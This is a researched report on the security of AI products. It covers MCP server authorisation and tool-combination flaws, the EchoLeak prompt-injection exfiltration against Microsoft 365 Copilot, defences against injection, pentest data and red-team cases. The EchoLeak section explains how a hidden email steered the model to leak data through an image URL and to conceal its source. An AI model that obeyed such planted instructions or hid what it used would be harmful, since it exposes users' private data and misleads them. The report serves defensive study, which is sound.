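An MCP server that connects to a database holds a password for it, and the client may hold a token that proves to the server whom the client is acting for. The model needs neither credential. If the server doesn't check the client's token, anyone who can reach the server can use its access to the database, which makes the server a confused deputy.

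Unlike a remote server, a local server runs on the employee's own laptop. The application starts it with a command from a configuration file, then exchanges text with it through a channel called standard input/output, or stdio. The local server takes its credentials from the laptop's settings and needs a login less because it doesn't accept network connections.

### Authorisation, version by version

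The first Model Context Protocol (2024) specification left out authentication and authorisation, though it described ways to add them as under consideration. Developers could build their own login, but the standard set no rules for it.

In March 2025 the maintainers added a framework based on OAuth 2.1, the latest version of a common method for letting a program act for someone without having their password. The employee signs in to an authorisation server, such as the company's login service, which gives the client a token. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) traces the changes since then.

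| Version | Change to authorisation |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No rules |
| March 2025 | Optional framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Clients must state which server they want a token for |
| November 2025 | New recommended way for clients to identify themselves to an authorisation server |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorisation server a response came from |

The June 2025 change addresses the risk that a malicious server takes a client's token and tries to use it at another service. If the token names the server it is for, the other service can reject it. The July 2026 change addresses confusion between authorisation servers, which could lead a client to send credentials to the wrong one. But the Model Context Protocol (2026) rules require clients to check a response's issuer only when the response names it, and they recommend, but do not require, that authorisation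 servers include the name.

Authorisation was still optional in the June 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025). *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as optional in November 2026 too, and adds that developers adopt it inconsistently. A server can therefore follow the standard without requiring a login.

Thousands of MCP servers existed before the protocol had an authorisation framework. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that the directory MCP.so listed 4,774 servers on 27 March 2025, one day after the date on the first framework. A listing doesn't show that anyone used the server. Later that year, *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected 8,401 projects from six markets and classified more than half as low-value or abandoned.

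A new version of the standard does not change servers that are already running. Dhamsania warns that servers from the standard's first year probably rely on assumptions that the maintainers have since dropped.

### What researchers found in the servers

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) detected more than 21,000 MCP servers on the public internet. He ran a testing program with 34 modules against some of them, and 91.8% of those tested lacked OAuth. He also counted 687 tools that let a caller run operating-system commands without any access controls.

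The 91.8% may include servers that exposed nothing private. Some servers use another kind of login, and a server that searches public documentation may not need one. Servers that refuse unknown users are also harder to test from outside, so open servers may be overrepresented in the test. The 687 tools are more worrying, because there is rarely a good reason to let strangers run commands on a server.

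Padilla found that 41.6% of confirmed servers had disappeared within three days, and took this as a sign that developers deploy them quickly without a security review. That may be true, but a server can also disappear because it was a short trial or its address changed.

According to *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026), Hasan and colleagues made the first large study of servers' source code in 2025, covering 1,899 servers. Zha and colleagues have since examined 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. Their system uses a language model to help match each tool to the code that runs it, and then to suggest how an attacker's input could reach a dangerous operation. Fixed checks discard suggestions that don't fit the code. The system also looks for ways to combine tools on the same server.

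One server in the study had two tools that were unsafe in combination. The first ran commands but blocked dangerous ones, such as the command to delete files. The second wrote files. An attacker could use the second tool to write a blocked command into a file, then ask the first to run the file. The first tool allowed this because it checked only the text of the request. Each tool could pass a test on its own, and a conventional code scanner would not detect a link between them because neither calls the other; the model or the user decides to use them in sequence.

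The system produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, 31% of which involved combinations. To see how many were real, the researchers took 150 reports from 100 servers and tried the attacks in a sandbox.

| Type of report | Tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Single tool | 130 | 105 |
| Combination of tools | 20 | 19 |
| Total | 150 | 124 (83%) |

They also tried the last step alone for the 19 confirmed combinations, and it never produced the same effect. The combination really was necessary.

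If a similar share of all the reports were real, the collection would contain more than 20,000 flaws. That is a rough estimate from a small sample, and it doesn't show what share of servers are vulnerable, because one server can have many flaws. The researchers also assumed that an attacker could call the tools. For a server on someone's laptop, an outsider would first need a way to do that, such as prompt injection.

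*Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) reports 253 confirmed flaws in 118 servers, a smaller set of results that supports the same conclusion.

### Alt Security and the AWS server

In November 2026 the security firm Alt Security told Newsweek that it had found dozens of flaws in software built around MCP. Its researchers first searched by hand, then used an AI testing tool they call Peter. One of them, Yuval Elbar, said the second, faster phase took three days. The software's makers had fixed the five flaws that the firm had made public, but had not yet fixed many of those it had reported privately.

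One of the flaws was in a server from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that lets an assistant manage a customer's cloud account. Elbar's team got past some of its authentication checks and carried out unauthorised operations in a test account. Amazon confirmed the flaw on 27 October, thanked Elbar and told users to upgrade.

The server could be set up to accept OAuth tokens from a customer's login service. It checked each token's signature, issuer and expiry date but not which application the token was for, according to Amazon's bulletin as reproduced in thenote.app's *AWS Latest Bulletins* (2026). If a company used the same login service for this server and a lunch-ordering app, someone with a token for the lunch app might be able to use it to run commands in the company's cloud account. Since June 2025 the standard had required clients to state which server they want a token for, but that only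 helps if the server checks. A tester could have found the flaw by requesting a token for another application and presenting it to this server.

Amazon had disclosed two other flaws in this server earlier in the year. AWS's *CVE-2026-4270* (2026) describes a way around the server's restrictions on local files. AWS's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026) describes a flaw affecting an optional policy that let customers forbid particular operations. If the server failed to load the policy's data at startup, it kept running and skipped the policy check on every request.

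Two of Amazon's database connectors had read-only modes that didn't fully work. AWS's *CVE-2026-18954* (2026) reports that one server missed two kinds of instruction that write data. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) reports that an outsider could run programs on the machine hosting the database by planting a database command in content that the other server would later process.

Amazon's developers had thought about security in all these cases, since each flaw is a gap in a control they had written. Deployers of the database connectors could add a second barrier by giving the server a database account without permission to write or run programs. The database would then refuse such a command even if the connector let it through.

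Noa Hen, Alt Security's co-founder, told Matthews that the flaws came mainly from how developers had implemented MCP, not from the protocol. The AWS flaws fit that description. But searching individual products will mostly find faults in those products, so it isn't a strong test of whether the protocol is sound.

*Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) compared MCP with function calling, an older approach in which developers connect tools to a particular company's model themselves. Across 3,250 attack scenarios on seven models, attacks succeeded 62.6% of the time with MCP and 73.5% with function calling, although MCP was more exposed to attacks aimed at the model, such as prompt injection. The models are now old, and the result depends on which attacks the researchers chose, but it doesn't suggest that developers would be safer if they went back to writing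 every connection themselves.

### The dispute over launch commands

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* blames shared code in the software kits (SDKs) that Anthropic publishes for building MCP products in languages such as Python and Java. The kits include a function that starts a local server by running a command the application supplies.

This is harmless when a developer chooses the command for a server on their own laptop, but dangerous when an application lets someone else supply it. Several AI tools had a web page where visitors could add an MCP server without logging in, and the machine hosting the tool would run whatever command they entered.

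An attacker could also reach the function through a model. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (bdtechtalks) describes an attack on Windsurf, a code editor with an AI assistant. When a developer visits a web page that contains a hidden instruction, the assistant follows the instruction and adds a command to the editor's configuration file. The editor then runs the command without asking the developer for approval.

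OX Security says it ran commands on six live platforms. It lists ten affected products, only three of which had been patched when it published. It estimates that up to 200,000 servers are vulnerable and cites 150 million downloads of the affected packages. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* treats these as rough estimates, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

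OX Security argues that Anthropic should fix the kits, since developers who build on them inherit the danger without knowing it. It proposed four changes, which flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists:

- run only servers described in a manifest (a fixed description of what to start), never a free-form command
- block high-risk programs by default
- require developers to switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before a command can include variable parts
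- require directories of MCP servers to verify who made each one

Anthropic declined to change the design and called the behaviour "expected". According to OX Security, Anthropic considers the way the kits start servers a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking what they pass to it. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that "expected" is the only word Anthropic itself put on record. LangChain and Microsoft also said the behaviour was by design. According to bdtechtalks, they argue that a universal standard has to let developers start servers however they need.

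The security company ARMO also defended the design. It argued that starting an MCP server is no more dangerous than running "git clone" or "npm install", commands developers use every day to fetch and install other people's code. On this view, a developer should check an MCP server as carefully as any other package.

Both sides agree that the function runs whatever command it receives, but they disagree about whether the makers of a shared kit may assume that every application has checked where the command came from. ARMO's comparison works for a developer who installs a server on purpose, but less well for Windsurf, where nobody decided to install anything, or for a web page that accepts commands from strangers.

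The CVE numbers are slight evidence for Anthropic's position. A single flaw in shared code would get one number, but OX Security's list has nine numbers for ten products, so most of the flaws were counted as separate mistakes. LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT also fixed their products without any change to the kits.

Yet the kit can make it too easy to pass on a stranger's command, even if the application is at fault for doing so. The same mistake in so many products is good evidence that developers did not understand what the function would do. Some of the proposed changes would work better than others. Upsonic, one product on OX Security's list, already restricted which programs could run, but an attacker could get around this by giving a permitted program harmful arguments. A dangerous mode that is off by default looks more promising because developers could keep the feature but would have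 to notice the risk. However, they might switch it on just to clear an error message.

### Testing a shared component

The official Python kit also had a flaw of its own. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports that a malicious server could redirect a client's OAuth exchange and steal its credentials. The maintainers fixed this in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, but developers who build clients on older versions can still ship the flaw even if their own code is correct.

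Fixing a kit can protect thousands of products, but only after each maker adopts the new version and releases an update, and deployers install it. OX Security's claim that changing the kits would "instantly" protect everyone is therefore too optimistic.

Flaws also spread when developers copy code. Anthropic's own MCP server for Git, a system for tracking changes to code, serves as a model for other developers. The security firm Cyata found flaws in it, and Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* warns that many servers from other makers may have reproduced them. A copied flaw is harder to repair than a flaw in a kit, because a developer who copied the code gets no update when Anthropic corrects the original. Petri also cites a BlueRock study of more than 7,000 servers, which found that many let an attacker make them fetch an address the attacker chooses, possibly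 one inside a private network.

Shared components also make it easy for everyone to test their own part and miss the flaw. The kit's maintainers can confirm that the launch function starts a server, and the maker of a web tool can confirm that the settings page saves a new one, without either testing whether a stranger can use the page to run a command. Each can reasonably believe that the other is responsible for preventing this. A simple test is to open the finished product without logging in, add a server whose command creates an empty file, and check whether the file appears.

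OX Security submitted a malicious test entry to 11 directories of MCP servers, and nine accepted it, so deployers can't assume that a directory has checked the servers it lists.

Dhamsania reports that Microsoft and the US National Security Agency both advise organisations to put a common checkpoint in front of all their MCP servers instead of trusting each server to check identities and permissions. The organisation then has only one login check to test, and a server is no longer open to everyone if its developer forgot to add a login check. But the checkpoint has to let permitted requests through, so if an employee's assistant may both write files and run commands, a hidden instruction could still get it to write a forbidden command into a file and run the file.

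## The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the startup Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal a company's private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. The outsider only had to send an employee one email. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak, and it later received the number CVE-2025-32711. The flaw existed even though Microsoft had decades of experience with security testing and had built several defences against prompt injection into Copilot.

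### How Copilot finds an answer

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. If an employee of the online shop asks when the contract with the lamp supplier ends, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, stored files and Teams chats, as well as the company's internal SharePoint sites. It puts the best-matching passages into a prompt with the question, and the model writes an answer. The model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Aim's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025).

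Outsiders can't log in to a company's Copilot, and Copilot can read only what the employee using it is allowed to read. But anyone can send that employee an email. If the email matches a question the employee asks, Copilot puts it in the same prompt as company documents such as a contract.

RAG systems often convert passages and questions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Microsoft had not published how Copilot's search worked, so Aim couldn't predict which questions would bring up its email. Aim wrote a long email that touched on many workplace topics, and Copilot retrieved it for a variety of questions.

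Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The employee did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, which someone who uses Copilot for daily work is likely to do eventually.

### The checks that failed

Microsoft's first check was a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injection and keep it away from the model. Aim got past it with an email that read like ordinary instructions to a colleague and never mentioned AI. Ravia notes that there are few good collections of real prompt injections for training such classifiers. Microsoft also couldn't have blocked every email containing instructions, because a lot of ordinary office mail contains them.

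Once the email was in the prompt, nothing stopped its instructions from affecting how the model used the company's internal documents. The model followed them and picked out the most sensitive information it had been given. Aim calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source directs the model to data that the source has no right to see.

The information then had to leave the company. Copilot could not send email by itself, so Aim had the model write the information into a web address in its answer. When a browser opens an address, the server receives the full address, including any data in it. Microsoft's code was meant to remove links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it missed some of the ways to write a link in Markdown, the formatting language those answers use.

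An ordinary link would have sent the stolen data only if the user clicked it. Browsers load images automatically, so Aim had the model produce an image with the data in its address. The code that removed links also missed the image.

The last check was the page's content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load images. Aim's server was not on the list, but many of Microsoft's own services were. One of them, part of Teams, would fetch any address it was given. The browser contacted Teams, which then sent the data to Aim's server. Aim had already found a similar route through SharePoint, but that one required the employee to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site.

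Copilot normally shows which documents it used, but the email also contained an instruction not to mention the email, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, compares the visible result to a broken image.

An attacker could have taken anything in the prompt for that conversation, including earlier messages and documents Copilot had retrieved. The weaknesses in the link filter and the Teams service were ordinary software flaws that a conventional tester could have found without knowing anything about language models.

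### The repair and what Microsoft said

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that Microsoft tried to fix it in April but found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the complete repair to May. Microsoft and Aim disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Gruss considered the repair very slow, and said it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

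The flaw has a critical severity score of 9.3. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. In its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft wrote that it published the CVE entry only "to provide further transparency". Without that entry, customers might have learned of the flaw only from Aim.

Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that no customers were affected. It was in a good position to check, because data stolen by Aim's main route would have passed through its Teams service. But Microsoft did not explain how it checked, either in the advisory or in its statement to Goldman, and customers could not easily check for themselves. Ravia said that no setting available to a customer's administrators would have prevented the attack.

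### How a database separates commands from data

Microsoft classified EchoLeak as a form of "injection", according to the GCVE vulnerability database. This broad category covers programs that fail to neutralise special elements in text before passing it to another program. The best-known example is SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous, because prompt injection lacks the reliable fix that SQL injection has.

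Suppose the shop's staff look up orders by typing a surname into a box. A careless programmer pastes whatever they type into a command written in SQL, the language of the database:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'
```

The quotation marks show the database where the name starts and ends. If someone types O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the name after the O, and the database processes "Brien" as part of the command, which just produces an error message. But an attacker can type something that forms a valid command after the apostrophe, such as one that returns every order.

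The fix is a parameterised query:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?
```

The program sends this command to the database and supplies the surname separately. The database interprets the command before it processes the surname, so nothing in the surname can change the command. If someone types an instruction to delete every order, the database searches for a customer with that surname and finds none. The programmer doesn't need to anticipate or recognise the attack.

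### Why a prompt has no such boundary

Suppose a manager asks the shop's assistant to summarise a customer's review. The application converts the request and the review together into one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, based on the whole sequence. The sequence has no equivalent of the question mark in the SQL command, where the application could put the review so that it is treated only as data.

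Developers can put markers around the review and train the model to ignore instructions between them. This makes an attack less likely to work, but the markers are also tokens in the sequence, and training only changes how likely each response is. David C describes these methods as attempts to add the ideas of "instruction" and "data" to a technology that doesn't distinguish between them.

There is also no character, like the apostrophe in the surname, that a developer could remove. "Tell the manager to stop selling this lamp" could be an angry customer's opinion, which belongs in the summary, or an attempt to control the assistant. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase.

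He prefers to treat a language model as a confused deputy whose confusion developers can't fully eliminate. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, put prompt injection in a category that covers both classical injection and confused-deputy attacks. The confused-deputy description is more useful to a designer because it directs attention to what the model is allowed to do.

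### How prompt injection developed

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. According to Reddy and Gujral, Perez and Ribeiro that year distinguished attacks that make a model do a different task from attacks that make it reveal its hidden instructions. In both, the attacker could type the prompt directly. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the indirect form, using hidden text on a web page to take control of a chatbot that read the page.

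Early attacks could be as simple as a direct order in a Wikipedia article. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes how newer ones resemble social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use on people. A 2025 attack on ChatGPT looked like a routine email about a company restructuring. Detecting such a message is about as hard as detecting a lie, and filters often lack the necessary context.

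*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that an injected instruction can also enter the memory of an agent that keeps notes between tasks and affect its work long after the original message is gone.

### Whether developers expect to solve it

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* that such attacks were, much like scams on the web, "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic also warned, when it released results for Claude Opus 4.5, that no browser agent was immune to prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security non-profit, still called it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

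Developers became more optimistic the next month, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in Anthropic's browser tests. But *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol showed a failure rate of almost 3% for indirect attacks. The security company PromptArmor says that its attacks have succeeded against leading models from every provider.

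Models have become much harder to attack, and the email that worked on Copilot in early 2025 might well fail against Opus 5. However, a good test result covers only the attacks that the testers tried. A parameterised query blocks SQL injection whatever the attacker types and however often they try, but training has not yet produced a similar guarantee for models. Even a small failure rate matters for an assistant that reads email from strangers, because an attacker whose email fails can easily send another.

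### Limiting what an attack can do

Developers can limit the damage from any attacks that succeed. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects customers to sometimes deceive the worker, so the payment system limits how much the worker can refund.

Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three. The Frontier Model Forum mentions a proposal never to let an agent have all three at once, but this makes the agent less useful. For example, Copilot could ignore email from outside the company, which Reddy and Gujral believe would have defeated EchoLeak by design. But an employee who asks about the lamp supplier's contract probably also wants Copilot to use the supplier's emails from last week.

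Reddy and Gujral suggest a compromise in which Copilot would use internal sources by default and outside email only when the user asks. It would not mix the two in one answer without permission. The employee could still get both pieces of information, but might have to ask twice and compare the answers.

Developers can also block links and images that could carry data out. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), Amazon stopped displaying links in its assistant Amazon Q for Business after researchers found that the assistant could leak data through them, so users could no longer click through from an answer to a web page. A less drastic option is to allow links and images only from a short list of sites, though EchoLeak shows that developers need to check each site on the list too.

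Permissions that expire after each task would give an attacker less access, but the Forum notes that they are awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from the user's inbox.

Some newer designs separate untrusted content from the agent's decisions. Suppose an employee asks an agent to send a supplier's latest price to a colleague, Priya. A design called CaMeL first turns the request into a short program with steps to find the supplier's email, extract the price and send it to Priya. Separate software runs the program and tracks where each value came from. An instruction hidden in the email might produce a false price, but it can't add a step or change the recipient. Microsoft's FIDES also controls how information flows through an agent, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

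This comes closest to the protection of a parameterised query, but the agent can't plan its steps in advance for many useful requests. If the employee says "sort out whatever the supplier is asking for", the agent has to take some direction from the email.

The third option is to ask the user. If ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, OpenAI's Safe Url system can show the user the information and ask for confirmation, or block the transfer. A similar check might have stopped EchoLeak before the browser loaded the image. But an agent that waits for approval can't work unattended. The Forum also warns that users may click through requests without reading them, which creates an "illusion of oversight". Confirmation is therefore most useful for a few serious actions, such as payments or sending private data outside the company.

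David C adds that if an organisation can't accept the risk that remains after such measures, a language model may be the wrong tool for the job.

### Whether better testing would have caught EchoLeak

The case for better testing is strong because this type of attack was well known. Researchers had demonstrated indirect prompt injection in 2023, and Willison had seen similar data leaks in "a dozen different products" before EchoLeak. One of those leaks was in Copilot. *Trust No AI* describes a flaw reported to Microsoft in February 2024, in which a malicious email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link, though the user still had to click it. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, six months before Aim reported EchoLeak.

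After that repair, the obvious next step was to look for other ways of getting data into a link or an image. Microsoft's testers could have tried several things:

| Weakness | A test that could have exposed it |
|---|---|
| The classifier accepted an email that looked like office mail | Rewrite blocked attacks until one gets through |
| The filter missed some ways of writing links and images | Run every form that Markdown allows through the filter |
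| An approved Microsoft service fetched outside addresses | Ask each approved service to fetch a page from a test server |
| An outsider's email could affect the handling of internal files | Put a fake secret in a file, send an email from outside, and check whether the secret leaves |

The second test is the most persuasive example. Markdown's link formats are public, and an automated test could cover all of them in seconds. Testers would not have needed to discover the whole attack, because Aim's route depended on getting past every check. Repairing the filter alone would have stopped the attack.

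The complete attack passed through the email system, Copilot's search, the model, the link filter, the browser and Teams. As with the MCP launch function, each team could test its own part and miss the danger. A Teams engineer, for instance, might see nothing wrong with a service that fetches web addresses for previews. Gruss told Goldman that his team spent about three months working out how Copilot operated. He said Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points but failed because AI is so unpredictable and there was so much to protect.

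Reddy and Gujral also blame a lack of mature methods for testing AI products. The right tests are easy to list once an attack is public, but before that, Microsoft's testers would have had to choose among a huge number of possible combinations. The failed repair in April is the best evidence of how hard this was, because Microsoft already knew exactly which attack it was trying to stop.

Still, Aim worked from outside Microsoft, while Microsoft's testers could read the source code and talk to the people who wrote it. According to Reddy and Gujral, more than 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024. For a product with access to that many companies' email, three months of specialist work before release would have been a reasonable expense.

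Better testing would probably have found the gap in the link filter and stopped this attack. It would have been much less likely to find every way an email could make Copilot leak data. Microsoft has since published another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-42824, that let an outsider obtain information over a network. Its advisory classifies the flaw as "command injection" but doesn't explain how the attack worked.

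## What security tests of AI products find and what they leave unknown

Aim Labs, which had no contract with Microsoft, spent three months working out how to attack Copilot. More often, companies pay for penetration tests of their own products. Cobalt sells these tests, and its records allow the most direct comparison between AI products and conventional software.

### AI products in Cobalt's penetration tests

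The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 16,500 tests that Cobalt ran at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Cobalt removed details that could identify its customers and gave the records to Cyentia for independent analysis. Each flaw in a tester's report counts as one finding.

In tests of AI applications, 32% of findings were rated high-risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Customers had fixed only 38% of the high-risk findings in AI applications, the lowest rate for any type of test. They had fixed 77% of those in APIs, the interfaces programs use to send each other requests, according to Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026).

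Suppose testers report 100 flaws in AI applications and another 100 in conventional software. At these rates, the results would look like this:

| Out of 100 findings | AI applications | Conventional software |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 32 | 12 |
| High risk and fixed | 12 | 9 |
| High risk and still open | 20 | 3 |

The last column is only a rough estimate because it combines the 12% for all tests with the repair rate for APIs, but it shows about seven times as many serious flaws staying open in the AI applications. The repair rate for generative AI used to be lower. Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025) put it at 21%, which would leave 25 of the 32 serious flaws open.

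Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) claims that for every serious AI vulnerability that customers fix, two more remain open. This rounds up the ratio in the company's own figures, which is about 1.6.

Cobalt also breaks the AI findings down by type and gives a severity figure for each, which appears to be the share of findings of that type rated high-risk.

| Type of finding | Share of AI findings | Share rated high risk |
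|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Insecure output handling | 10.2% | 24.4% |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 6.2% | 28% |
| Excessive agency | 4% | 37.5% |
| Insecure plugin design and model theft | 0.5% | 50% |

Insecure output handling means an application passes the model's text to another program without checking it. If the shop's assistant writes a reply containing a script, the customer's browser might run it. Excessive agency means the model has more permissions than its task requires. Cobalt stresses that AI applications also have the flaws of ordinary ones, so a web application with a chatbot can be vulnerable to both SQL injection and prompt injection.

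### How far to trust the comparison

The 32% is a share of findings and doesn't show how many serious flaws each product had. A product with three serious flaws and six minor ones has a high-risk share of 33%. A product with five serious flaws and 37 minor ones has a share of only 12%, although it is in more danger. Testers may also pay less attention to minor faults in an AI application because they spend their time attacking the model, which would raise the high-risk share.

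Testers use judgement to rate the severity of a flaw, and their ratings are probably less consistent for AI products than for conventional software. They have decades of experience rating SQL injection, while prompt injection is newer and its danger depends on which data and tools the model can access. Two testers could reasonably disagree about the severity of a prompt injection that makes a chatbot reveal its system prompt.

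The AI sample is also small. Cobalt doesn't state the number of AI findings, but all the percentages in its breakdown fit a total of about 400. For instance, 151 out of 402 is 37.6%, and 52 out of 151 is 34.4%. A multiple such as 800 would also fit. If the total is about 400, the 50% in the last row is one finding out of two, which is too few to mean much. The overall 32% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, or somewhat more because one badly built product can supply many findings, but it would still be far above 12%.

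Cobalt's customers chose to pay for a test, which suggests that they take security more seriously than most companies. If so, untested AI products are probably less secure. But companies may also choose to test the products that worry them most, which would make the figures overstate how insecure AI products are in general. Cobalt also has a financial interest in companies worrying about AI, and although Cyentia did the analysis, it could only use what Cobalt's testers recorded.

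The repair rates are also not fully comparable, because customers have had up to five years to fix the older findings in conventional software, while most AI findings are probably recent. But half the high-risk AI flaws that customers fixed took 36 days or less, so the age of the findings is unlikely to explain most of the gap between repair rates of 38% and 77%.

Gunter Ollman, Cobalt's chief technology officer, attributes the low fix rate largely to faults in the models, which a customer's security staff often can't fix. He recommends blocking the model's access to data instead of waiting for its maker to fix it. A customer who does this may remove most of the danger even though the finding stays open, so the number of open findings somewhat overstates the risk.

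The median repair time for high-risk AI findings rose from 19 to 36 days in a year. Cobalt calls this a sign of maturity, saying teams that used to fix only the easy flaws have started on the hard ones. That could be right, since the repair rate also rose, but the figures would look the same if teams had become slower at each repair and more persistent.

The objections weaken the exact ratio of 2.7 between the high-risk shares more than the basic result, which is that testers regularly find serious flaws in AI applications, and customers leave most of them unfixed.

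### Old and new flaws in one attack

Cobalt's percentages don't show how the flaws in a product work together. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a more detailed account from Microsoft's AI red team, describes how the team works. Microsoft set up the team in 2018, and by October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 generative AI products.

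The red team starts with the harm that a failure could do and works backwards to how someone could cause it. A model that summarises patient records therefore gets different tests from the same model in a creative-writing tool. For each attack, the testers record the system, the person they are imitating (who may be a criminal or an ordinary user who meets a failure by accident), the steps, the weakness that made the attack possible and the result. The red team only looks for problems, and the product teams have to fix them.

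In one operation, testers examined an AI product that processes video. They scanned the services it used and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video files. They then uploaded a malicious playlist file. A playlist normally tells a program where to fetch pieces of video, but the old version of FFmpeg could also fetch data from addresses inside the company's private network. The testers obtained details of internal systems from the reply.

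Routinely checking the product's components against a list of known vulnerabilities could have revealed this flaw, but no prompt to the model would have. The product team updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access, so that the next flaw in it would do less damage.

In another operation, the testers wrote prompt injections in a language for which models have little training data, and used them to learn the names of the product's internal Python functions. They then planted an instruction that made the model write a script calling those functions. When the product ran the script, it sent out private user data. A tester who reviewed only the code or only the model's answers might have missed the flaw, because the functions could seem safe for internal use and the script could seem merely odd.

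Some flaws arise from how the model interacts with the conventional software around it. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work by Weiss and others on assistants that send replies over an encrypted connection. The encryption hid the text but not the length of each token, and an eavesdropper could use those lengths to reconstruct replies accurately. The fix was to change how the product transmits data.

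The team found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. For example, a model that reads text and images usually refused harmful requests given as text but often complied when the testers placed the same instructions on top of an image.

The study is good evidence that these combinations occur in real products. It can't show how often they occur, because it presents five selected cases and gives no count of the flaws the team found. It also comes from employees writing about their own company's products.

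Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate their method with a scammer who emails a hidden instruction to an assistant that summarises mail, causing it to produce a malicious link. They published this in January 2025, the same month Aim reported EchoLeak, so Microsoft's red team understood this type of attack.

### How often attacks succeed

Model developers now publish attack success rates for prompt injection. The term covers at least two measurements: the share of all attempts that succeed, and the share of test scenarios in which an attacker succeeds at least once within a fixed number of attempts. The second rises with the number of attempts allowed, so a rate is hard to interpret unless the developer also states how many attempts the attacker had.

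Anthropic tested its browser extension for Chrome with a program that tries and combines attack techniques known to work, making 100 attempts in each environment.

Results for four earlier models show how much test conditions matter. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures for that model from the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. The Decoder also reports Gray Swan's later results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, along with Anthropic's browser test.

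| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | The same | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | The same | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Agent that controls a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
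| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | The same | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |

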